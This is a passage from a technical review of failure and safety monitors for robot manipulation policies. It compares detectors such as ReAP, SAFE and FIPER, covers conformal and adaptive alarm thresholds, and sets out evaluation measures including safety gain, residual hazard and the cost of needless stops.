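ReAP is designed to raise an alarm before the robot moves. One network estimates risk from the current camera images. Its training target is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from zero to one in a failed run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A second network predicts future image features from the current ones and the planned actions. The first network then estimates the risk from these predicted features, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

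ReAP predicts ten actions ahead for most policies. At an illustrative rate of 20 actions a second, this gives half a second's notice, which is useful for blocking a bad movement but not for calling a person.

Liu and colleagues tested whether ReAP's prediction depends on the planned actions by replacing them with actions from another run of the same task. ReAP's combined score for accuracy and earliness fell from 0.68 to 0.62. But the network that uses only current images scored 0.67 without prediction, and the two together scored 0.70. These results are for OpenVLA, where ReAP predicts only one action ahead, so they provide little evidence about longer predictions.

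In 40 test runs per task on a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. FIPER also reached 80% on the cubes. The prediction added about 14 ms to the policy's computing time.

### Inputs, speed and typical misses

The times in this table add to the policy's own planning time, except for RoboMonitor, which runs separately. They were measured on different graphics processors, so only large differences are meaningful. The last column is mostly inferred from how each method works, because the studies rarely count missed failures by type.

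| Monitor | Input | Score | Training data | Time per check | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | many sampled plans | change in their spread | none beyond runs for setting the threshold | 157 ms | the same failed grasp, repeated |
| VLA-FAIL | one plan and internal features | disagreement or novelty | the policy's own training data | 1–3 ms | a confident stop or an ignored instruction |
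| LogpZO (FAIL-Detect) | features of observations | distance from successful runs | successful runs | 10 ms | a failure that looks like a normal attempt |
| FIPER | features and sampled plans | novelty and scatter of plans | successful runs | 158 ms | a familiar-looking failure with steady plans |
| SAFE | internal features | learned failure score | successful and failed runs | under 1 ms | a kind of failure absent from training |
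| RoboMonitor | images and instruction | probability of failure | unlabelled runs and 52–100 labelled ones | 180–200 ms | a failure the cameras can't show, such as a loose grip |
| ReAP | images and planned actions | current and predicted risk | successful and failed runs | 14 ms | a consequence beyond the predicted actions |

A slow monitor can affect the robot's behavior as well as delay the alarm. If the policy has to wait for the monitor, it acts on older images, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that this delay can push the robot into unfamiliar situations.

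### Early warning and late recognition

A monitor can seem to detect failures quickly just because it raises many alarms. Liu and colleagues compared several monitors on π0 in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. They used conformal prediction to set thresholds at five target false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%, then averaged the results. The first two columns of the table are derived from their published accuracy and timing figures. The last column gives the average time of the first alarm in failed runs as a percentage of the run's length, counting a missed failure as 100%.

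| Monitor | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 94% | 79% | 24% |
| LogpZO | 84% | 12% | 45% |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 52% |
| SAFE | 84% | 11% | 38% |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 40% |

STAC detected failures earliest, but it interrupted four out of five successful runs. ReAP had the best combined score for accuracy and earliness because it raised the fewest false alarms, although it missed the most failures. A factory that loses ten minutes with every needless stop might prefer ReAP, while one that handles fragile parts might prefer SAFE.

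The last column also doesn't show whether an alarm came before the failure. If a robot drops a box 20 seconds into a failed 60-second run, an alarm at 24 seconds counts as 40% even though the box is already on the floor. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by marking the start of each failure by hand. At the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, FailureSpot's alarms came slightly before the marked start on average. But the researchers' labels count the moments before the start as normal, so a useful early warning lowers the accuracy for individual moments.

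How early an alarm must come depends on whether the robot can undo the failure. A robot that misses a grasp loses a few seconds, and RoboMonitor's recoveries show that detecting a failure afterwards can be enough. If a glass is sliding towards the edge of a table, the monitor needs to predict the fall, or at least raise an alarm before the next movement.

### Task failure and physical danger

All these monitors detect task failures, but a safety monitor has to detect breaches of the envelope. The two don't always happen together, as these warehouse robot cases show.

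| | No breach | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeds** | the box is in the bin | the box is in the bin, but the gripper rose to 1.9 m on the way, above its 1.8 m limit |
| **Task fails** | the box falls onto an empty floor | the arm presses a hand against the shelf with 150 N and drops the box |

Training can make it harder to detect harm during a run that completes the task. ReAP is trained to predict zero risk at every moment of a successful run. If the robot squeezes somebody's fingers but still puts the box in the bin, the squeeze is labeled as zero risk. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek are also trained on task outcomes, so they have the same weakness. Developers could label such runs as failures, but they would first have to notice the contact, for instance from the arm's force readings.

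Responding to a task failure can also be dangerous. A robot that has dropped a box may reach down for it just as a person bends to pick it up. The limits on speed, force and distance therefore have to stay active during recovery, whatever the task monitor reports. Seligmann and colleagues write that VLA-FAIL offers no formal safety guarantee and can't be the only safeguard around people.

None of these studies reports measures of injury risk, such as contact force or distance to a bystander. In ReAP's real-robot tests, the alarms didn't change what the robot did, so the results can't show whether stopping or retrying would have helped. RoboMonitor's trials tested the response, but only for two tasks and with recoveries prepared in advance. All the published computing times were measured on graphics processors, not on a safety controller with a performance level.

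The tests were also short compared with a robot's working life. Forty trials don't show what happens when gripper pads wear smooth over several months or somebody moves a camera. Developers will probably also update the policy in that time, which changes its internal features. They would then have to retrain a probe like SAFE on new runs, including failed ones. VLA-FAIL doesn't need failed runs, but they would have to pass the training data through the updated policy, a step that took about an hour for one of the six tasks.

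## How are alarm thresholds set, and what do their guarantees cover?

Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The share of alarms that are real depends on the threshold and on how rare danger is. Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 shows a dangerous situation, and a monitor flags 95% of the dangerous frames and 5% of the harmless ones. In a million frames, it would flag 950 dangerous frames and 49,950 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

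| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous frames | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 harmless frames | 49,950 | 949,050 |

About 2% of the alarms (950 of 50,900) are real. At 10 frames a second, the monitor raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than one harmless frame in 1,000. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms tire the people who investigate them and erode their trust in the system.

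### Persistence filters

A persistence filter, like the one for the helicopter's satellite reception, raises an alarm only after several flagged frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of flagging three harmless frames in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. That would leave four or five false alarms an hour. The actual reduction in false alarms is smaller because a reflection that causes a false flag in one frame is usually still there in the next.

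At 10 frames a second, waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 s, most of the 0.25 s that the warehouse base can spare in front of a person. A danger visible in only two frames never triggers the alarm.

Seligmann and colleagues had to heavily smooth their measure of disagreement between plans to get good detection rates, but their novelty score needed no smoothing. A cumulative sum is another way to combine many readings.

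### The split conformal threshold

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past scores so that a chosen error rate holds if new cases resemble the past ones. In the split version, developers calibrate the threshold on runs that weren't used to train the monitor. Suppose they have *n* successful calibration runs and give each a single score, such as the highest value the monitor produced during that run. They want at most a share *α* of new successful runs to trigger an alarm.

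1. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the order in which the runs came makes no difference, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking.
2. If the threshold is the *k*-th smallest calibration score, the new run exceeds it only by taking one of the *n* + 1 − *k* places above it. The probability of that is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1).
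3. This probability is at most *α* if *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*). The threshold is therefore the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 runs and *α* = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score, and 5 of the 100 possible places lie above it.

A stricter target needs more runs. With *α* = 0.001, the formula requires a score ranked at least 0.999(*n* + 1), which exists only if *n* is at least 999. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one false alarm every two shifts, on average, on a line that packs 500 reels a shift.

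Experiments on real robots rarely have enough runs to set a conformal threshold for a low false-alarm rate. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs for each real-robot test in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, so they couldn't target a rate much below 7%.

Some studies leave out the "+ 1". With 14 runs and *α* = 0.10, the full formula gives the largest of the 14 scores, while the ordinary 90% quantile is typically the 13th smallest. On average, 13% of new successful runs exceed that 13th score, rather than the intended 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary quantile and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

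The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, so the threshold they actually get may be better or worse. With 99 runs, about one calibration in twenty produces a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, in which the error rate stays within its limit with a stated probability over the calibration data. To be 90% sure of a rate of at most 5%, the developers would have to use the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th.

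### One threshold for a whole run

Small error rates per check add up over a run, as in the earlier example of a vision-language model that is wrong on 1% of frames. If a one-minute run has 120 checks, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.8% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Real scores change slowly, so nearby checks are not independent and the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

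Using each run's highest score avoids this problem, because a run raises no alarm only if its highest score stays below the threshold. For the consistency check STAC, Agia states the guarantee as a limit on the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. With one-minute runs and *α* = 0.05, that means at most three false alarms an hour on average, compared with 1,800 for the frame-by-frame monitor above.

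A single constant threshold has to lie above the scores of the most difficult part of the task, which makes it insensitive during the easy parts. A time-varying band has a separate threshold for each moment. The method comes from Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, who showed how to calculate a band that contains an entire new curve with a chosen probability. Park and colleagues build their band as follows:

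1. They divide the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, they calculate the mean score at each moment.
3. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation above that mean, scaled to allow for normal variation.
4. They choose a multiplier *q* that is larger than a share 1 − *α* of these deviations.

If the scale is the spread of the scores at each moment, the threshold is the mean plus *q* times the spread. Here is an invented example with *q* = 2.5.

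| Moment | Mean score | Spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving towards the box | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Closing the gripper | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

A score of 0.30 triggers an alarm on the way to the box, although the same score would be normal during the grasp. With a constant threshold of 0.65, that score would not trigger an alarm.

The two groups matter because a run used to calculate the mean lies closer to it than a new run would. *Foresight* (2026) calculates the mean, the spread and the deviations from the same runs, so its band is probably slightly too narrow.

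Time-varying bands work badly when runs differ in speed. If the robot waits three seconds for somebody to pass, its ordinary grasp may be checked against the low threshold meant for the next phase. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold for this reason. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does the same, noting that unfamiliar conditions can change how fast a policy works.

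*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates two constant bands, one on successful runs and one on failed runs. A new run outside both bands is neither a normal success nor a known kind of failure. The second band gives the operator more information but requires recorded failures.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A threshold calibrated on successful runs limits the average share of similar successful runs that trigger an alarm, but it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. For example, a monitor that ignores its sensors and raises an alarm at random in 5% of runs meets a 5% false-alarm target but misses 95% of the failures.

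The limit also doesn't apply to each situation separately. Suppose 90% of a robot's runs are by day and 10% are at night. If the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of the day runs and 41% of the night runs, the average is 5%, but night operators would probably switch the monitor off. Developers can set a separate threshold for night runs, but they need enough successful night runs to calibrate it.

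Finally, the guarantee lapses when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, a changed environment and different operator behaviour as causes. Park and colleagues also describe the guarantee as only approximate for tasks outside the calibration set. A guarantee based on ninety-nine runs recorded on one afternoon therefore covers only that afternoon's conditions, and many of the changes that a safety monitor should detect fall outside them.

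### Calibrating with perturbed runs

One response is to include changed conditions in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAFE, the detector that reads a policy's internal features. It reruns the policy with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, then uses the new runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

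They tested the result on a real arm under stronger changes, including new tasks, new objects and different lighting. The table shows the results for the policy π0. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the monitor detects, and a perfect score is 1. ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots detected failures against false alarms. Both come from thresholds set for values of *α* between 0.1 and 0.9.

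| Monitor | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.732 | 0.000 |
| SAFE | 0.409 | 0.263 |
| SAFE, perturbed runs in training only | 0.584 | 0.265 |
| SAFE, perturbed runs in calibration only | 0.448 | 0.342 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.541 | 0.381 |

A full ROC curve covers false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and guessing gives an area of 0.5. The curve here covers only the false-alarm rates that the chosen thresholds produced, so 0.5 is not the chance level. If those rates ran from 10% to 60%, for instance, guessing would score 0.175. Always predicting failure scores 0.000 because it gives a single point, with no area under it. SAFECAST's 0.381 is therefore not evidence that it does worse than guessing. The rise from 0.263 is also hard to interpret, because a method gains area just by having thresholds that cover a wider range of false-alarm rates.

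SAFE and SAFECAST did less well on F1, where both scored below the 0.732 achieved by always predicting failure. That score implies that about 58% of the test runs failed. A monitor that stops every run is useless in practice, but its higher F1 suggests that SAFE and SAFECAST missed many failures. At *α* = 0.1, SAFECAST's F1 was only 0.303, which is what a monitor would get by detecting 18% of the failures with no false alarms. For the policy π0-FAST, however, SAFECAST reached an average F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.748 for SAFE and 0.765 for always predicting failure.

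Recalibration alone can make a monitor less sensitive. At *α* = 0.05, adding perturbed runs only to the calibration data lowered the F1 for π0 from 0.153 to 0.128, probably because successful runs in a cluttered scene have higher scores and so raise the threshold. More kinds of perturbation didn't necessarily help. In simulation, F1 was generally lower when lighting, table surface and sentence structure also varied than when the only perturbations were distracting objects and simple rewording. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

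### Limiting missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues set a threshold to meet two targets: a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures detected in time. An alarm is in time if it comes no later than when the failure becomes apparent. They use the Learn-then-Test procedure, which needs both failed and successful calibration runs. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely for a threshold that misses either target. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

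With 80 successful calibration runs and a 20% limit on false alarms, a threshold passes the test only if at most 6 of the runs trigger an alarm, whereas the conformal formula would allow 15. With this stricter limit, both targets hold with a probability of at least 90% for runs like those in the calibration set, instead of only on average.

The study compared the procedure with two conformal methods for setting thresholds on the same detector. It used 14 simulated tests, each with its own data split or set of held-out tasks. "Held" means that the measured false-alarm rate stayed within the limit. The last two columns are averages.

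| Limit on false alarms | Method | Thresholds found | Held on familiar tasks | Held on new tasks | False alarms on new tasks | Failures detected in time on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Learn-then-Test | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 10% | Highest score per run | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 16% | 35% |
| 10% | Time-varying band | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 15% | 26% |
| 20% | Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 16% | 37% |
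| 20% | Highest score per run | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 37% | 62% |
| 20% | Time-varying band | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 31% | 47% |

On familiar tasks, the conformal methods' false-alarm rates averaged 19% and 18%, consistent with their guarantee that the average will not exceed 20%. An individual threshold can still produce a rate above 20% without violating that guarantee. None of the guarantees applies to new tasks, where the conformal methods' false-alarm rates rose well above 20%.

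Learn-then-Test held up better on new tasks largely because it was more conservative. With a 20% limit, its false-alarm and detection rates on those tasks were almost the same as those of the highest-score method with a 10% limit. At 10%, the highest-score method met its false-alarm limit on new tasks in half of the tests. Podolinsky and colleagues' statement that the conformal methods did so in at most 21% of tests is therefore true for limits of 20% and above, but not for 10%. The main advantage of Learn-then-Test is that it can return no threshold, so an engineer who asks for 10% learns before deployment that the detector and its calibration data can't support that rate.

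The two targets also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. If a share *π* of runs fails, the monitor detects at least a share *β* of the failures, and at most a share *α* of successful runs triggers an alarm, then this share is at least

*πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)*.

Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71% of alarms are real if the monitor raises false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs and detects at least 35% of failures in time. But about 58% of the runs in their simulated data were failures. For a robot that fails in 2% of its runs, the same two limits guarantee only that at least 3% of alarms are real.

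### Thresholds that adapt during operation

A fixed threshold may raise false alarms when a healthy robot starts working in new conditions. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* gives the example of a mobile robot that drives onto different terrain. An adaptive threshold instead follows the recent scores. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common update rule:

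*new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α)*,

where *e* is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and *η* sets the speed of adaptation. With *η* = 0.1 Nm and *α* = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.095 Nm and each quiet check lowers it by 0.005 Nm. The long-run alarm rate settles at 5% whatever the scores do, provided that the threshold stays within bounds.

The threshold can also adapt to a fault. Atarmla proves that a lasting rise of *δ* in the scores causes only about *δ/η* extra alarms, after which the alarm rate returns to *α*. The worn bearing that added 1.5 Nm to a joint's residual would cause about 15 extra alarms before the threshold adjusted to it. If the wear developed evenly over a month of 20 eight-hour shifts, with one check a minute, these would be spread among 480 ordinary alarms and raise the alarm rate from 5% to 5.16%.

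When a monitor adapts more slowly, the same fault produces more extra alarms, but false alarms after a harmless change also last longer. No detector can avoid this conflict completely. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drifts of up to 0.1 Nm an hour in either direction. If a fault adds 0.2 Nm an hour while a harmless drift subtracts 0.1, the readings rise by 0.1 Nm an hour, as they could in a healthy robot. Harmless drift can therefore hide a fault that grows up to twice as fast as the tolerated drift, however large the fault becomes.

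Learned models of normal behaviour can have a similar weakness. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* studies gradual changes in what a simulated agent observes, and reports that the anomaly detector treated a regular oscillation as normal variation.

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) adds a second threshold that keeps clearly abnormal readings out of the update. This prevents readings from a burnt-out motor from shifting the monitor's baseline for normal operation, but readings from a slowly wearing bearing may never reach the second threshold and so would still be included in the update.

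The fixed limit suggested earlier for monitors that update their baseline would help with such slow wear. If the noise in the joint's residual has a standard deviation of 1 Nm, the adaptive threshold settles at about 1.6 Nm on a healthy joint, 2.3 Nm when cold grease adds 0.7 Nm, and 3.1 Nm with the worn bearing. Limiting the threshold to 2.5 Nm would let the monitor adapt to the grease, but the worn bearing would still trigger alarms on 16% of checks.

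## How are monitors tested and compared?

Studies usually compare monitors by accuracy or by ROC-AUC, but neither figure shows how much safer a monitor makes a robot.

Accuracy is the share of runs that the monitor classifies correctly. If a robot fails in 1% of its runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. ROC-AUC doesn't reward such a monitor, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. The two invented monitors below both have a ROC-AUC of 0.75.

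| False-alarm rate | Failures detected by A | Failures detected by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

A factory that tolerates false alarms in 1% of successful runs should choose monitor A. Monitor B detects more failures than A only if the factory lets the robot stop needlessly in over a third of its successful runs.

Both measures also leave out the consequences of a missed failure, so missing a hand in the gripper's path counts the same as missing a dropped box. They can leave out timing as well. Agia replayed recorded runs and counted a failure as detected if the alarm came at any step of the failed run, so he reported the detection time separately.

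A high ROC-AUC may not reflect an ability to predict failures. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated tasks in which every failed run lasted until the 220-step time limit. A score that only counted the steps so far reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.000. Another monitor measured how long the gripper had barely moved. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when only the early part of each run counted.

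### Was the alarm in time?

An alarm can prevent harm only if

*detection delay + response time < time from the start of the failure to the harm*.

The share of failures detected in time, which Podolinsky and colleagues used as a target, is more informative than the average delay. Suppose a glass starts to slide and will reach the edge of the table 0.8 s later. If the robot's arm needs 0.5 s to block it, the alarm has to come within 0.3 s. A monitor with a delay of 0.1 s in half of such cases and 0.45 s in the other half has an average delay of 0.275 s, which is within the limit, but half of its alarms come too late.

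*PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, counts an alarm after the last useful moment as a false positive, even when the failure is real. It also scores each correct alarm by how close it comes to that moment, with 1 as the ideal. If the last useful moment is 4 s into the run, an alarm at 3 s scores 0.75. Liu and colleagues instead reward earlier alarms in their combined score for ReAP, so the two scores can rank the same monitors in opposite orders. Waiting until the last moment lets the robot do more work, but leaves no margin if the computer is slow or a brake is worn.

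The last useful moment also depends on how the robot responds. To find it, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted failed runs several times from each saved point. In some restarts the policy carried on, while in others the robot first froze, put down anything it was holding and pulled back its arm. They counted a saved point as recoverable if the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of completing the task in the remaining time.

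Of 66 failed runs with the policy OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a saved point from which the policy could still succeed by carrying on, and 33 had one from which the recovery movement worked. The last such point typically came at step 44 for carrying on and step 64 for the recovery movement. In 32 runs neither response worked from any saved point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have helped. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the recovery movement reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 to 41 out of 87.

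When the policy carried on, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable point. For OpenVLA-OFT, about 73% of alarms raised at random times would also have come too late, so a timing result is hard to interpret without the result for random alarms on the same runs.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the whole robot. For each test case, *S* is a score for the safety of what happens next and *M* is a score for progress with the task. With an average over all test cases, the measures are

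*safety gain = average of (S with monitor − S without monitor)*

*residual hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S with monitor)*

*availability cost = average of (M without monitor − M with monitor)*.

In the simplest scoring, *S* is 0 when the monitor accepts an error and 1 otherwise. *M* is 0 when it rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. For *n* test cases, the measures then become

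*safety gain = rejected errors / n*

*residual hazard = accepted errors / n*

*availability cost = rejected correct outputs / n*.

Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 60 of these errors and 90 correct outputs. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 0.10.

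The simple scoring treats all errors as equally serious. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car which mistakes a stop sign for a 30 limit is in more danger than one which mistakes a 30 limit for a 20 limit. Developers can score such errors differently, but they have to base the scores on a hazard analysis of the particular robot.

A monitor can look good or bad depending on how it is scored. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a network that detects pedestrians, and had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly. In 53 runs, they disturbed the images with effects such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

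| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the monitor catches three quarters of the errors and rarely rejects a correct output. But without the monitor, 15% of the scenarios led to an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of these accidents. The availability cost rises to 0.8 because the car stays stopped after an alarm, so a single false alarm early in a run stops it for most of the run. The simulation overstates this metric, since a real car could drive on. It also makes the monitor look safer than it is, because the simulated car stops instantly.

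False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another of their experiments, a drone in an emergency chose a landing zone from camera images, and the monitor rejected zones that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejected every zone, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 81% of the hazard when they scored each zone separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone came down.

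### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They kept only the 64% of their 12,212 synthetic training images that lay inside the stated ODD. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor fitted to the full set could have learned to accept approaches that the ODD excludes.

The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as dangerous if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. This happened in 20.2% of the images. Three monitors checked each image in series:

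1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the permitted approach. For instance, the aircraft had to be at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4° to either side.
2. The OOD monitor checked whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, level of detail and number of edges were within the usual range of the training images.
3. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checked whether the network's internal features stayed within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

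The ODD and OOD monitors come first because they don't need the network's output. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
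| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors almost halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but 31% of all images were safe ones that they rejected. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains.

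However, much of this gain comes from rejecting many images. The three monitors rejected about 41% of the test set. Rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the actual 0.097. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20% without any monitor. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors. The ODD monitor's rejections may be justified even when the network is correct, because the safety assessment doesn't cover landings outside the ODD.

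Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The OOD monitor's results varied widely.

| Disturbance | Hazard without monitor | Residual hazard with OOD monitor | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 |
| Severe fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 |

Under mild noise, the monitor left no hazard because it rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the network had processed correctly, so switching the network off would have been just as safe. Under medium frosted blur, the monitor missed 85% of the errors, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties it checks.

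Dario and colleagues argue that high rejection rates are acceptable for such images because disturbances like these are rare in practice. The written ODD requires clear weather, which supports their argument for fog, although their ODD monitor had no weather data to check this requirement. The argument is weaker for noise if a camera's images get noisier every evening. Dario and colleagues conclude that all the monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

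### The price of a needless stop

Developers need a common unit to weigh safety gains against lost availability. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used one reset, meaning resetting the task and starting again. They counted the time for a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset. In one of their main tests, the policy failed in 13.7% of runs, and each failed run wasted time worth 0.23 resets before it reached the time limit.

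An ideal monitor that stopped every failed run at the start would save those 0.23 resets. The task would need a reset in any case. Stopping a successful run costs about 1.24 resets, for the reset itself and the new attempt. The highest false-alarm rate at which the ideal monitor still pays off is therefore

*(0.137 × 0.23) / (0.863 × 1.24)* = 2.9%.

The monitor that measured how long the gripper had barely moved detected 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133. With detection that late, acting on its alarms would help only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%, and acting on the alarms added 0.08 resets per completed task compared with using no monitor. A timer that stopped every run at step 168 nearly matched the result without a monitor.

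Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also checked whether the usual measures would have revealed this problem. Five measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation showed no saving over running without a monitor in any of 15. A monitor modelled on SAFE did reduce costs in some other tests with weakened policies, which failed more often.

These results depend on the assumption that an undetected failure wastes only time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset unless the monitor stopped it, the same formula would allow the ideal monitor a false-alarm rate of about 14%. An injury would be far worse than a reset, so the study is better evidence about productivity than about protecting people.

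### Test methods

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | when the monitor would have raised an alarm, given real sensor noise | what the robot would have done after the alarm |
| Simulation | how the same situation develops with and without the alarm | effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Fault injection | the exact detection delay, because testers know when the fault began | how often the fault occurs, or how the monitor handles other faults |
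| Staged hazards on hardware | whether the whole chain from sensor to brake works | the response to hazards too dangerous or too varied to stage |
| Closed-loop trials with and without the monitor | whether the monitor improves the outcome | the effect on rare accidents |

A robot in operation usually has no independent source for the right answer, so *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends recording all images and sensor readings and labelling them afterwards. It also recommends repeating the evaluation periodically, because the robot's surroundings change.

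Engineers can use a simulator to try different responses from the same starting point, but slow simulations limit how many cases they can test. In He and Schumann's flight simulator, each run along the runway takes about three minutes. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five conditions would require 100,000 runs, or about seven months. Their software estimates where safe behaviour ends and chooses new runs near that boundary. It also showed that a hand-made training set covered only normal runs and none in which the aircraft enters halfway along the runway.

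The simulation also needs testing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states and reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly each time. But a stricter check showed that some restarted runs received different camera images from the original runs, so the team had to repeat them.

Fault injection works in simulation and on hardware. Testers can delay camera images by 0.3 s, add a constant to a force reading or unplug an encoder. They can also easily choose faults that suit the monitor. A test with only frozen images is weak evidence of how a monitor performs when images arrive late. Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor would look excellent in a test with noise and poor in one with frosted blur.

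Tests with staged hazards, such as a crash-test dummy placed in front of a robot arm, include the effects of real brakes, floors and delays. Testers can repeat these tests only a limited number of times, and a dummy doesn't jump back or reach out a hand as a person might.

To find out whether a monitor helps, testers have to compare runs with and without it. Ajith and colleagues let RoboMonitor trigger recoveries on a real robot, but their trials had no comparison group without the monitor. The 13 successful recoveries suggest a benefit, though the robot might have completed some of those tasks anyway. Comparisons also need enough trials. If a robot completed 35 of 40 trials with a monitor and 30 of 40 without it, the difference could easily be chance. Showing an effect on rare failures takes far more test hours. Matching the starting positions and randomizing whether the trial with or without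 the monitor comes first would make the comparison fairer.

### How test data leak into thresholds

A monitor can also look better than it is because its developers used the test data to choose it. Suppose ten monitors each detect 80% of failures in the long run, their misses are independent, and developers test them all on the same 20 failures. On average, the highest-scoring monitor will detect between 18 and 19 of them, or about 93%, although it is no better than the others. The same happens when developers try many thresholds and report the one with the best test result.

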